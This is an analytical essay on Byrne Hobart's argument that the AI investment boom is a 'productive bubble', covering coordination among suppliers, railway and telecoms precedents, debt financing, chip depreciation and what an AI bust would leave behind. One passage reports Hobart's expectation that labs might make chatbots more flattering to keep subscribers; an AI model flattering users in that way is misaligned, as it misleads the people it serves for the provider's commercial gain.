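# Byrne Hobart on whether the AI boom is a productive bubble

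## What Hobart means by a productive bubble

Byrne Hobart is an investor who writes The Diff, a newsletter on finance and technology. In February 2023, shortly before the run on Silicon Valley Bank, he wrote there that the bank was "technically insolvent", and Arena Magazine's *Bubbling Up* credits that call with making his reputation. His co-author Tobias Huber is a writer and angel investor, and both are partners at Anomaly, a technology investment firm. In *Boom*, Hobart and Huber (2024) argue that rich countries have stagnated since about 1970 because they have grown averse to risk, and that bubbles are one of the few forces that counter this. Their cases run from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme to Bitcoin, and they name generative AI as a striking current instance. A bubble is productive if it leaves society better off, even if it ruins many of its investors, and if Hobart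 and Huber are right, the AI boom could do both.

In ordinary economic usage, a bubble is a price far above what an asset is worth. A share is worth the income its owner can expect, discounted for the wait and the risk. If it will pay $5 a year indefinitely, and investors can earn 5 per cent on something equally risky, it is worth $100. Buyers who pay $200 because they hope to sell at $250 are in a bubble. *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Goldfarb and Kirsch, opens with the Radio Corporation of America, the leading radio manufacturer of the 1920s. One share cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at the peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Although radio had a real future, people who bought at the peak had lost 97 per cent of their money by 1932.

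In *How Bubbles and Megaprojects Parallelize Innovation*, published in The Diff in 2020, Hobart described a bubble in two ways that he called equivalent. In the first, investors pay high prices without regard to what assets are worth. In the second, the money flowing into a market makes the investors' theory look correct. In an example he borrows from the programmer and investor Paul Graham, investors in 1998 liked the internet partly because Yahoo's revenue was growing, so they funded start-ups, which spent the money on Yahoo advertisements, which made Yahoo's revenue grow. Hobart prefers the second description because it explains how a bubble works and gives some idea of when it will break.

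But a loop of this kind and overpaying can each occur without the other. Much of the difficulty in Hobart's argument arises because he moves between them.

### Inflection and mean reversion

Hobart and Huber sort bubbles by what investors believe about the future. In a mean-reversion bubble, investors expect a past pattern to continue and bet heavily on small differences. In an inflection bubble, investors decide that the future will be "meaningfully different from the past" (quoted by Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles*). The dot-com boom is the model example of an inflection bubble. Amazon's backers were paying for a shop with unlimited shelves that could make recommendations to every reader, rather than a slightly better bookshop. Hobart and Huber (2024) put the wealth lost in the collapse at almost $6 trillion, and weigh that against the growth in internet users from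 16 million in 1995 to 300 million in 2000.

Hobart's contrasting case is American housing before 2008, which he discussed in detail on Complex Systems' *Boom, busts, and long term progress with Byrne Hobart*. Nobody had found a radically better way to build a house. Lenders had better data on how house prices and mortgages had behaved, and they used it to bundle risky mortgages and divide the bundle into slices, so that one group of investors took the first losses and another took the last. The safest slice would fail only in a catastrophe, as long as new borrowers resembled the old ones. That stopped being true when demand for the bundles drew in people nobody would have lent to before, while the building boom supplied jobs and rising house values that made them look creditworthy.

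Borrowing then turned bad loans into a financial crisis. Hobart's example is an investor who buys $100 of the safest slices with $3 of their own money and a short-term loan for the rest. If the slices might be worth only $95, the investor could lose the full $3 and the lender could lose $2, so the lender declines to renew the loan. When many lenders do this at once, investors have to sell, and prices fall much further than the mortgages justify.

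For this reason the distinction in *Boom* is also about finance. Mean-reversion bubbles tend to be funded by credit and inflection bubbles by equity, which is money from shareholders, who can lose it without having to sell anything to repay a lender. Hobart and Huber expect the type of belief to match the type of financing, and it often does, but their own model case, the dot-com boom, is mixed. Thompson points out that shareholders bore most of the losses on internet companies, whereas the telecoms companies that laid fibre-optic cable had borrowed, and many went bankrupt. Hobart thinks more money went into the networks than into the dot-coms. He also told City Journal in November 2024 that investors in the electricity boom of the 1920s were "genuinely and correctly optimistic" about electrification, but that the electric utilities were "massively levered". A boom built on the beliefs of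 an inflection bubble can therefore still be financed by debt, as the housing bubble was, and how a boom is financed largely determines how far the damage spreads.

### How excitement coordinates investment

Hobart's case for inflection bubbles rests on investments that are worth little alone. His main example in the 2020 essay is the car. A car is of little practical use unless its owner can buy petrol at the other end of the journey. The oil industry, in turn, needed a new use for its product once electric light had begun to replace kerosene lamps. In 1920 the United States had fewer than 100,000 places to buy petrol, mostly groceries and hardware stores that sold it by the can. By 1929 it had 300,000, almost all filling stations. Over roughly the same decade, oil production rose from 1.0 million to 2.58 million barrels a day. Oil prospectors and car makers in the 1920s were betting on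 each other's success, and a failure in either industry would have ruined both.

The two sides can invest at different times, provided that some time passes between spending and results. Company A invests, and company B invests in response. A's investment then matures and enlarges the market for B's product, which arrives in the next period. B's success encourages A to invest again. Hobart said in Lux Capital's *Why financial booms and busts are the key to our progress* that software and computer chips worked this way for decades. Software companies wrote programs too demanding for the computers of the day, while chip companies designed chips too powerful for the software of the day, and each side trusted the other to deliver on time.

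Some projects have no natural first step because each part depends on the others. In 1955, one engineer could sketch a lunar lander and another a spacesuit, but neither had a customer until somebody committed to building everything. President Kennedy's deadline for a moon landing gave all of them a reason to start. The Manhattan Project was a more extreme case. The government built the largest power station yet constructed to supply the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, although neither the plant's enrichment process nor the bomb was certain to work. Hobart thinks people who attempt such projects one step at a time run out of money and enthusiasm before they finish.

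A government can order all the parts of a project, but in a market each firm needs a reason to believe that others will build the rest. For Hobart, shared over-confidence provides that reason. Writing for the venture capital firm a16z, he defined a bubble as "an objectively irrational shared belief in a better potential future" and described the irrationality as a way for people to show one another that they take their plans seriously. High share prices have a similar effect, because outsiders take them as a sign that there are related businesses to build.

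An illustration with invented numbers makes the logic exact. Three firms each consider investing 10. Each receives 15 if all three build, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a firm believes that each of its rivals will build with probability *q*, independently of the other. The chance that both build is *q*², so the firm's expected profit is

15*q*² − 10

and it should invest only if *q*² is greater than 2/3, which means that *q* must exceed about 0.82. At *q* = 0.7 the firm expects to lose 2.65. It stays out, and the others stay out for the same reason, although all three would have gained 5 by going ahead together.

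A bubble raises *q*. Rivals announce their spending in public, easy money makes it less likely that one of them will fail halfway, and fear of missing out draws in hesitant firms. At *q* = 0.9 the expected profit is 2.15, so all three build, and each turns out to have underestimated the chance that the others would. The threshold rises with the number of parts, so a technology with many missing parts may require every firm to be nearly certain that the others will build. If ten firms must all build, each needs to put every other firm's chance of building at about 0.96.

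Building in sequence would remove the guesswork, since the second firm could watch the first, but it would take longer. Suppose each part takes three years and investors require a 10 per cent annual return. If all three firms start together, each needs to receive 13.3 at the end to break even, so 15 is enough. If they build one after another, the first firm has to wait nine years and needs 23.6, so it never starts.

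Hobart told City Journal that firms with matching delusions "sort of escape the prisoner's dilemma", but these firms are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each wants to build if it expects the rest to build, so confidence in the others can help. In a prisoner's dilemma that confidence would change nothing, because each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Even in an assurance game, confidence cannot make customers pay enough to give each firm 15. If they will pay only enough to give each firm 8, a bubble leads all three to build and each loses 2, where more cautious firms would have lost nothing. Hobart accepts the point in outline, saying in the same interview that the joint decision is "delusional if one side is wrong".

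Hobart follows the economic historian Carlota Perez, author of *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), in arguing that speculative manias pay for the "installation" of infrastructure on which investors lose money, and that wide and profitable "deployment" follows the crash. He adds that a mania also leads many people to invent complementary products and methods at once. Thompson calls this "cognitive capacity", alongside the physical capacity Perez describes.

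Others support a moderate version of this view. *The Bubble Triangle*, a chapter from a general history of bubbles, says one possible benefit of bubbles is that they fund technological projects more than a fully efficient market would. It cites William Janeway, a successful venture capitalist of the dot-com years, who argues that several valuable technologies would not have appeared without bubbles.

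### Has the word changed its meaning?

In his 2024 *Book review* on Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey found the claim that bubbles are good "somewhat true". He thought this was partly because the book redefines "bubble" in ways that help make the claim true. The book's concept covers financial manias, but also the Manhattan Project, Apollo and "filter bubbles". These are groups that wall themselves off from outside opinion, with examples ranging from the QAnon conspiracy theory to the vaccine maker Moderna. *Are We Under-Bubbled?*, a review in The New Atlantis, likewise found that the book's several definitions leave it unclear what counts as a bubble. A commenter on the 2020 essay had already objected that a company that plans around a wrong forecast has not necessarily taken part in a bubble.

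Hobart's reply, in the *What's Your Problem?* episode *How Bubbles Power Breakthroughs* (2025), is that the Manhattan Project counts as a bubble because it had the feedback loop. The more seriously physicists such as Robert Oppenheimer took the bomb, the more seriously others took it, until they were designing it. That is a fair account of how the project gathered its people, and it matches the second of his 2020 definitions. But it leaves out price, and investors could not have overpaid for shares in the atomic bomb because there were none to buy.

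McCluskey's objection therefore succeeds against the broad claim. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are good evidence that ample money and a deadline allow people to work in parallel, but not that overpriced shares have the same effect, because a government that can place orders does not need a mania to raise *q*. A definition based on intense shared vision also makes it easy to select only the visions that came true. The New Atlantis reviewer remarks that the book contains little about the Dutch tulip mania or Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founders turned to fraud when the technology failed.

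McCluskey also doubts one of the main commercial cases. Hobart and Huber treat Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a prophecy that chip makers fulfilled because everyone planned around it. McCluskey rates this as mostly false and points to Wright's law, the observation that costs fall as cumulative production rises, which applies in many industries without any such prophecy. Hobart made a similar point on Complex Systems, saying that people get better at making nearly anything as they make more of it. The two explanations can be combined, since somebody has to buy the growing volume of chips and shared expectations may have helped to find the buyers. But expectations would then have strengthened an existing tendency rather than created it, a smaller role than Hobart and Huber give them.

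A narrower version of the book's claim holds up. When investors overpay for several complementary industries at once, they can bring forward products that none of those industries would have built alone. The dot-com boom supports this claim, and the AI boom can test it because AI companies have shareholders and lenders who stand to lose money.

### Recognising one before it ends

Hobart does not claim to have a reliable test. He told Lux Capital that the irrational behaviour in a bubble is easy to identify in retrospect, and that many participants sense it at the time and join in anyway. Huber's rule, given in the same interview, was that a bubble is likely to be destructive if its investors expect the future to be more of the present, and more likely to speed up innovation if they expect a break with the present. The first kind usually has debt behind it. In his essay for a16z, Hobart poses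 two questions for judging whether the excitement is worth the price: how long can the trend last, and does success with one product make a company better at launching the next, as each new category did for Amazon?

These questions can all be asked while prices are still rising, and they help sort bubbles by type, but they are much less useful for judging whether the vision is correct. Hobart also told City Journal that when a boom acquires an internal logic and keeps pushing towards extremes, the world is probably heading for a very different equilibrium, but American housing in 2006 had an internal logic too. According to *Boom*, NASA's own analysis gave a 90 per cent chance of missing the deadline for the moon landing, so an informed observer in the early 1960s would have classed Apollo among the failures. Hobart says "we really lucked out" that the physics allowed the atomic bomb.

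Bitcoin is the hardest case for the theory, since its early supporters had as definite a vision of a different future as anyone in the book. In February 2025, more than sixteen years after Bitcoin's founding paper, Hobart judged that cryptocurrency had so far left the world worse off, but probably better off once future gains were counted. He added that general-purpose technologies often do net harm early on. That may be true, but it allows a defender of the theory to dismiss any disappointing result by saying that the benefits are still to come.

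The debt part of Huber's rule is easier to apply during a boom, because companies publish what they have borrowed, while nobody can know in advance whether a vision of the future is right.

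## Why Hobart expects AI to be overbuilt, as railways and telecoms were

Hobart wrote about AI as a contest between companies before he wrote about it as a bubble. In February 2023, in The Diff's *History Begins Again for Big Tech*, he focused on the threat to Google from Microsoft's much smaller search engine, Bing. Answering a question with a language model costs more than running an ordinary search. Google would be replacing its own cheap searches with expensive ones, while Bing would be winning customers from Google and spreading its fixed costs over more of them. Hobart was inclined to bet that AI would make the big technology companies bigger, because they had the most money, talent and data, although challengers had more to gain for the risk they took. He made no argument about overbuilding, and he described start-ups as struggling to raise money. He noted that investors had pushed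 up Microsoft's shares as the contest began, even though competition normally lowers valuations across an industry, and he expected that reward to encourage more competition.

Shortly before *Boom* came out in November 2024, Hobart told City Journal that he was "feeling pretty good" about corporate investment in AI. He and Huber had deliberately given AI little space in the book, partly because they saw many other potential bubbles, including in healthcare. That month on Complex Systems, the host, Patrick McKenzie, rather than Hobart, raised the idea that AI was pulling a whole supply chain along with it. McKenzie pointed to the number of capable people newly interested in generating power for data centres.

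By February 2025 Hobart was discussing AI in the book's terms. On What's Your Problem? he agreed with the host that AI had features of a bubble, including urgency, enormous sums of money and near-religious belief. He also recalled Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta telling investors that spending too little on AI was a bigger risk than spending too much. He said that both men knew competitors were listening, and that Nadella seemed to think Microsoft could win by outspending companies that took AI less seriously. Six months later Hobart set out the historical case for expecting a bust.

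### What earlier build-outs cost

In *What Would the Aftermath of the AI Bust Look Like?* (The Diff, August 2025), Hobart starts from the premise that every general-purpose technology that proved useful has at some point destroyed a great deal of capital through over-investment. By his figures, Britain invested 15 to 20 per cent of a year's GDP in railways over a few years in the 1840s. After the American panic of 1893, bankrupt companies owned a quarter of the country's railway mileage. He puts the bad investment in the 1990s telecoms boom at about 1.5 per cent of GDP when measured by write-downs (cuts to the stated value of companies' assets), and at more than ten times as much when measured by stock-market value.

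The two telecoms figures measure different losses. A write-down reflects money a company spent on cables and switches or on buying other firms. Much of the lost market value had existed only as a high share price, so the larger figure is a poor guide to how much surplus network the industry built.

Hobart also counts half of American railway construction as waste, because the country now has less than half the track it once had. That overstates the waste, since a line that carried freight for decades before lorries took the traffic had repaid at least some of its cost. The many bankruptcies soon after construction are better evidence of overbuilding. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes an earlier wave, in which railway companies tried to sell more bonds than investors wanted. Many of the companies failed and brought down one of New York's biggest banks, and the panic of 1873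 followed.

EconoFact's general conclusion is more cautious than Hobart's. It says that new technologies have seldom spread smoothly and that many have gone through a bust, which is easier to defend than a rule with almost no exceptions. A rule that losses will come "at some point" gives no date or amount, so it cannot show that the current round of spending is the excessive one. Hobart's own forecast was modest. He thought it would be historically normal if, in a few years, people decided they could have done without "the last $200bn of capex for now", which is less than four months of spending at the rate analysts forecast for 2026.

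He treats mobile phones as a rare exception. Chip factories that expanded to supply phones could sell to makers of PCs, servers and cars if phone demand disappointed. In developing countries, a mobile network also needed less capital at first than running a wire to every household. AI has the first advantage only in part, because the factories can make other chips, but the larger AI's share of their orders becomes, the less of the spare capacity other buyers could take up.

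### Demand that grows too slowly

Hobart argues that in most of these busts, people kept using more of the product. He calculates that American electricity consumption grew by 4.5 per cent a year over the 1930s. But anyone who invested in 1929 had to wait until 1935 for consumption to return to its 1929 peak. If a utility's capacity matched demand in 1929 and it borrowed to expand by 7 per cent a year, by 1935 it would have had 50 per cent more capacity than its customers needed. It would also have owed interest on the money it had borrowed to build the surplus.

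Internet traffic kept growing after 2000, partly because bankrupt owners sold network capacity cheaply, but this did not save the companies that made the equipment. According to the investor Tomasz Tunguz, revenue at Lucent, the largest telecoms equipment maker in North America, fell from $37.9 billion in 1999 to $11.8 billion in 2002. Suppliers sell equipment when owners expand the network, so their sales can collapse while use of the network is still rising.

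In Hobart's scenario for an AI slowdown, labs find that making models larger no longer improves them enough to justify the cost. Customers see little reason to pay for the next version, and orders for chip-making machines, data centres and electricity that had looked sensible turn out to be mistakes. He doubted that demand would disappear, because AI can substitute for so many kinds of work. The danger is that demand grows quickly, but more slowly than builders assumed when they spent the money.

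### Why the whole supply chain builds at once

Hobart applied his coordination argument to AI on 19 November 2025, in an interview with the technology talk show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's summary, *Byrne Hobart* (2025), investment at each stage of the supply chain makes sense only if suppliers at the other stages also believe in AI. If TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, doubts the demand, it builds too few factories. Nvidia then cannot ship enough chips, and the labs' models stop improving. High valuations encourage all of them to build more than current customers need, which Hobart thinks is how enough gets built for future customers.

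There is some evidence that the boom has drawn in missing parts. In November 2025, Ben Thompson cited two examples in Stratechery: Substrate, a start-up developing a new kind of machine for printing chips, and Extropic, which had announced a chip based on probabilities instead of ones and zeros. He thought both were far more likely to find funding than they would have been a decade earlier. But despite the shared excitement, the parts had not all grown at the same pace. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company had been short of the space and power to run its chips, not of chips.

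Power stations take much longer to build than chips, but their suppliers do not have to rely on optimism. Hobart noted that makers of gas turbines can bind their customers by contract, so they keep the sale even if enthusiasm for AI fades. Like shared belief, a contract lets the supplier go ahead without having to guess whether data centres will follow. It also moves the risk to the buyer, who still owes the money if demand is lower than expected.

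Coordination explains why companies build at every stage of the chain, but not why several of them build the same thing. If four labs each build enough capacity to serve half the market, they have built twice what the market needs, and each lab's confidence makes the others worse off. The investor Paul Kedrosky, interviewed by the journalist Derek Thompson in *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), sees the same confidence in the builders of nineteenth-century railways, who each expected to be among the few survivors who would buy up the rest. He also sees it in a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that only one, two or perhaps three AI companies will be left.

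Hobart's defence of overbuilding is therefore stronger for power stations and chip factories than for similar rival models. He seems to accept this, since he told TBPN that he doubted the world needed 50 general-purpose models near the frontier. He expected many narrow ones instead, such as a model that writes code in a single programming language.

### Who is paying

Derek Thompson points out that some of the richest companies in history are building AI's infrastructure, whereas indebted start-ups built many of the railways. A company with large profits from advertising or software can survive a data centre that loses money. But the spending is taking a growing share of these companies' revenue and spare cash, especially at Meta, and more of the money now comes from lenders. In July 2026 the technology blog DSHR (2026) reported figures from Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm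 Apollo, showing that AI accounted for nearly half of new investment-grade debt, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. AI also accounted for 87 per cent of venture funding.

Huber associated destructive bubbles with debt, and the AI boom has come to rely more on debt, as the telecoms boom did. The borrowers are stronger than most telecoms companies were, but lenders can ask too few questions when borrowers are strong. Kedrosky gives the example of a property investor who knows little about AI but is happy to lease a building to a big cloud company, because the tenant will certainly pay the rent. This is what economists call a rational bubble, in which each participant makes a reasonable decision but together they finance more than the technology can earn.

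Some of the money also circulates between suppliers and their customers. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had pledged investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which spend heavily on computing. Telecoms equipment makers did something similar in the 1990s by lending to their customers. Tunguz counts $8.1 billion committed by Lucent, $3.1 billion extended by Nortel and $2.4 billion promised by Cisco. Nvidia is mostly buying shares, so if a lab struggled, Nvidia would not face a loan default, but it would lose part of its investment and a large customer at the same time.

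Long-term commitments have grown faster than the revenue needed to meet them. In November 2025 Stratechery compared OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of infrastructure deals with its reported revenue of about $13 billion. The deals run over many years, but OpenAI could pay for them only with extraordinary growth.

### The argument of March 2026

Ben Thompson thought AI was plainly a bubble when he made that comparison. Four months later, in Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), he concluded that it was not one. He changed his mind because of agents, which are programs that direct a model through a task, check the result with other software and try again if it is wrong. Late in 2025, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI began to complete tasks lasting hours.

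Early chatbots produced one answer to each question. Reasoning models generate much more text before they answer, and an agent may call on a reasoning model many times. One person can also run several agents at once, so demand for computing can rise steeply even if few people use them. Thompson expected employers to pay for agents, because they already buy software that makes their staff more productive. He also thought the labs could keep some of the profit, since an agent works best when one company designs both the model and the software that controls it. Microsoft had planned to treat models as interchangeable, yet it had just launched a product closely based on Anthropic's.

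Every large cloud company was reporting more demand than it could meet, and Thompson took this as proof that their spending was justified. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a shortage shows that customers want more computing at today's price, not that they would pay enough to cover the cost of building it. Investors were also still paying part of the labs' bills. Thompson acknowledged that confident denials of a bubble are one sign of a bubble.

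Derek Thompson's view shifted the same way, though he was less certain. He had accepted Carlota Perez's account, in which investors build too fast and revenue arrives too late. He still considered the spending unprecedented, with private companies forecast to spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had doubled in two months, and OpenAI was reportedly adding $1 billion of annualised revenue a week. The payments company Stripe said AI companies were growing faster than any earlier generation it had seen.

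Kedrosky still argued that canals, railways, rural electrification and fibre-optic cable had all gone through the same cycle, in which the assets could not earn enough to service their debt. He expected AI to do the same, and said it would otherwise be the first exception in modern economic history. He added that no earlier build-out had combined loose credit, property, new technology and government support. He also suspected that the jump in revenue was a "sugar high" that would fade once most software engineers had adopted agents.

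That last point is his best answer to both Thompsons, because it lets him accept their figures and still predict a bust. His estimate of how much the boom contributes to economic growth is less reliable. He attributes 50 to 80 per cent of American GDP growth to it, depending on the quarter, while Hobart in August 2025 put growth in AI capex at about 6 per cent of the growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation. The difference in method explains part of the gap, but the estimates are too far apart for either to be a good guide to whether companies have built too much.

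### Usefulness, share prices and capacity

AI can be useful even if its shares are overpriced, its capacity is excessive, or both. Thornhill (2025) reported in *AI's double bubble trouble* that technology investors were distinguishing a "good" industrial bubble from a "bad" financial one. Thornhill thought both were probably under way.

Hardly anyone in this debate doubts that the technology works. Kedrosky calls AI incredibly important, and says that whether large language models work is a separate question from whether their infrastructure will be profitable. The gains to users are less clear. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent.

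Shares were expensive by historical standards well before the fall of 2026. The Shiller price-earnings ratio divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years. INET, an economics research institute which treats a ratio above 30 as a traditional warning of a falling market, reported that the ratio for large American companies passed 40 in November 2025. But the ratio had been above 30 since December 2023, and an investor who sold then would have missed a long rise.

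Technology shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. Yet Anthropic, which went public on 19 November, was trading about 45 per cent above its offer price by 4 December, according to Fortune. Investors had become more doubtful about the chip suppliers but were still paying a high price for shares in one of their largest customers.

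Whether there is too much capacity depends on how long revenue can keep growing at its present rate. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

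If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would reach almost $80 billion a quarter within a year, and its commitments to buy computing would look manageable. At 5 per cent a quarter, revenue would reach about $21 billion, and Anthropic would struggle to pay for the computing it had ordered, even though it would still be growing by more than a fifth a year.

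## What would remain after an AI bust

If AI companies cannot pay for the computing they have ordered, shareholders and lenders will lose money, but the chips, buildings, power stations and models will still exist, as will the people who have learned to use the models. Hobart's case depends on how much what remains would be worth, because a bubble is productive only if it leaves something useful behind. In his August 2025 essay in The Diff, he considered what would happen in an AI slowdown and concluded that AI would become very cheap and that some companies would do better than before.

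### From stalled models to a token glut

In Hobart's scenario, larger models no longer repay their cost, so new orders for equipment look unwise. He thought GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had meant to release as GPT-5, more or less fit this pattern because it was better than its predecessor but not worth paying extra for.

Construction would not stop at once. The owner of a half-built data centre should compare the cost of finishing it with what it will then be worth, and ignore the money already spent. Suppose a project costs 100 and its owner expects it to be worth 120. After the owner has spent 50, the expected value falls to 65. It still makes sense to spend the remaining 50 to get 65, because finishing the project loses 35 overall, while abandoning it would lose 50.

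This assumes that an unfinished project is worth nothing. If another company would pay 20 for the site, perhaps because it has a grid connection, the owner should sell and lose 30. An owner who had spent only 10 would cancel, because finishing would cost another 90 and bring in only 65. Projects near completion would still go ahead, so capacity would keep growing after forecasts of demand had fallen. Each new data centre would also push prices down, so if many owners finished their projects, each might receive less than 65.

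The labs would have chips they had bought to train larger models. Hobart expects them to use these chips to run trained models instead, producing what he calls the "Great Token Glut". A token is a word or part of a word, and labs charge by the token for what their models read and write. With more tokens to sell, and several models already good enough for most tasks, labs would have to compete on price.

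The size of this effect depends on how much computing goes into training. Deloitte put inference at half of all AI computing in 2025 and about two-thirds in 2026. Moving every training chip to inference would therefore double the capacity for serving users on the 2025 figure, but increase it by only about 50% on the 2026 figure. This step in the scenario has become less important, and a glut would now have to come mainly from new data centres.

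### Who gains and who loses

Hobart expects the main winners to be "wrapper" companies, which build products on other companies' models. A wrapper that helps accountants, for example, faces two common dangers. The next general-purpose model may do the same job, or the wrapper company may pay more for tokens than its customers pay for the product. Both dangers shrink if models stop improving and tokens become cheap.

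But a wrapper company's competitors would be buying the same cheap tokens, so customers might end up with most of the saving. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) expects users to gain a great deal even if many investors lose money. He expects profits to move to companies that have trusted data, reliable service and products built into their customers' work. The labs also sell their own wrappers, such as the coding tools Claude Code and Codex, so they could recover some of what they lost on models.

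Lab shareholders would still suffer, since much of a lab's valuation rests on models it has yet to build. Chip makers would lose orders. Users would get cheaper AI, but Hobart thought it might flatter them more. A lab with no better model to sell has to focus on keeping its subscribers, and an agreeable chatbot helps with that. He also expected a harsher labour market for office workers, in which someone whose productivity rose by 3 per cent a year could lose their job because the norm had become 4 per cent.

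Productivity could keep rising after the models stopped improving, because people would still be learning how to use them. They would find out which tasks to hand over, which to keep, and which tasks they had never bothered with were now worth doing. Hobart compares a model to a new graduate, who is clever but unreliable and needs a lot of background before doing useful work. Rich countries spend about 5 per cent of GDP on formal education, and he thinks much office work is further education. He expects a similar effort to go into making existing models useful.

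Institutions would also need time to adapt. Hobart told TBPN that companies are used to blaming a particular person for a mistake, and that large firms hesitate when nobody knows whether the employee or the model is at fault. He expects AI products to sell first to small companies that tolerate mistakes, then to larger ones as those customers grow. This could happen without better models, provided the existing ones stay in service.

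### Two kinds of fungibility

Hobart gives two reasons for thinking that AI investment would find other uses. One is that a model can do many kinds of work. If demand for automated customer service is lower than expected, the same model can write software or do research, although the price of that work may not cover the cost of the data centre.

A growing share of the money also pays for power, which has buyers outside AI. Electricity from a gas turbine or a reopened nuclear plant could run air conditioners, electric cars or aluminium smelters. Hobart compares this to New York neighbourhoods like the Garment District, where more profitable businesses have replaced the factories that gave them their names. The comparison makes his case look somewhat stronger than it is. Factories left Manhattan because other users were bidding up the land, whereas after an AI bust the owners of power plants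 would be looking for customers. A plant beside a remote data centre would also need transmission lines to reach them.

Ben Thompson also considers power one of the best things the boom could leave behind. In Stratechery he argued that if speculative investors went bankrupt, later owners could sell electricity without having to recover the full cost of construction. He thought the effect could be transformative for solar and nuclear plants, which spend little on fuel. It would be smaller for the gas turbines that many data centres have ordered, since a new owner would still have to buy the gas.

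### What lasts, and for how long

Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites a McKinsey projection that about 60 per cent of spending on AI infrastructure over five years will go to chips, servers and memory, 25 per cent to power and cooling, and 15 per cent to construction. Power, cooling and buildings, which last longest, would therefore account for about 40 per cent of the total.

| What remains | Likely life | What its value depends on |
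|---|---|---|
| Chips | Two to nine years, on competing estimates | Rents, running costs and the arrival of better chips |
| Buildings | 15 to 20 years or more | Whether later chips suit their power supply and cooling |
| Grid connections and power plants | Decades | Local demand and the price of fuel |
| Model weights (the numbers that training produces) | Indefinite, as files | Affordable hardware, and competition from newer models |
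| Software and methods | As long as people maintain and use them | Whether others can use them freely |
| Skills | Years, often a whole career | Whether they transfer to other tools |

The figure for buildings is based on comments by Amy Hood of Microsoft, who told investors that the company's space and power would last 15 to 20 years and that she was confident Microsoft would need them. Thompson would add chip factories to the list. The boom has encouraged TSMC and Samsung to build them in the United States, and the factories will outlast the chips they make now.

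Software and methods can outlast the companies that paid for them. Thompson's example is a browser feature that Microsoft introduced in 1999, while competing with Netscape. The feature let web pages fetch new information without reloading, so people could work inside the browser. It helped create two decades of online software and weakened Microsoft's dominance of computing, because these programs did not need Windows. Thompson counts such inventions as part of a bubble's "cognitive capacity", and they are hard to value in advance.

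### Chips are not railways

The strongest objection to the comparison with earlier bubbles is that chips do not last. "These are not railroads," Paul Kedrosky wrote in July 2025, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). He described data centres as short-lived facilities that repeatedly need new hardware to stay profitable. Thompson agreed that owners could not keep using old chips cheaply for decades, as later internet companies had done with the fibre-optic cable of bankrupt telecoms firms. He thought the bubble might disappoint to the extent that the money went into chips.

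If chips need constant replacement, even maintaining present capacity is expensive. The investor Chris Brightman told Fortune (2026) that most of the big cloud companies' spending was "maintenance" rather than growth. In that case, a bust that cut off the money would shrink the amount of useful computing capacity within a few years.

A chip can lose its value long before it breaks. Nvidia now releases a new AI chip every year, and each generation does more work with the same electricity. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that once Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the previous generation. *Depreciation* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog, explains that a chip becomes obsolete when its work earns less than its electricity costs. In their accounts, Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of their servers to six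 years in 2022 and 2023, while Amazon went to six years in 2024 and then back to five for some equipment.

The difference between two years and six matters a great deal to investors. According to the same post, Nvidia's B200 chip cost about $50,000 when it came out and later rented for as little as $2.80 an hour. At that rate, it would have to run constantly for about two years to earn back its purchase price, not counting electricity.

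### Would cheap power save the old chips?

On TBPN in November 2025, Hobart answered Thompson's objection. A chip loses value mainly because newer ones produce more tokens for each unit of electricity. If a bust slows the production of new chips, the old ones lose value more slowly. Power stations take so long to build that many would still open after the bust, making electricity cheaper. Older chips would then earn a higher margin on inference, and people would have plentiful AI at the level the models had already reached.

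The argument about new chips is the more important of the two, because cheaper power makes little difference to an old chip until its rent collapses. As a rough example, suppose an old chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 14 cents an hour. If it rents for $2.35 an hour, halving the price of power saves only 7 cents, or 3 per cent of the rent. The rent would have to fall by about 95 per cent, to 12 cents, before cheaper power determined whether the chip kept running. At that rent, the owner would switch it off if power cost 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, but would keep it on at 5 cents and earn 5 cents an hour after paying for electricity.

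That is about $440 a year, before staff and repairs, on a chip that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Hobart's reply can therefore be right about users and still offer investors almost nothing. It also assumes the chips are where power is cheap. Owners of Bitcoin-mining machines often move them in shipping containers to places with cheaper electricity. DSHR's Blog (2026) reported no known case yet of anyone doing this with Nvidia's AI systems, which need much more carefully controlled surroundings.

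Hobart accepted that the outcome was uncertain. He described CoreWeave, a company that fills data centres with chips and rents them out, as a bet on a narrow range of futures. AI has to be useful enough to keep CoreWeave's chips in use, but new chips must not improve so quickly that nobody wants the ones the company owns.

### What chip rents showed in 2026

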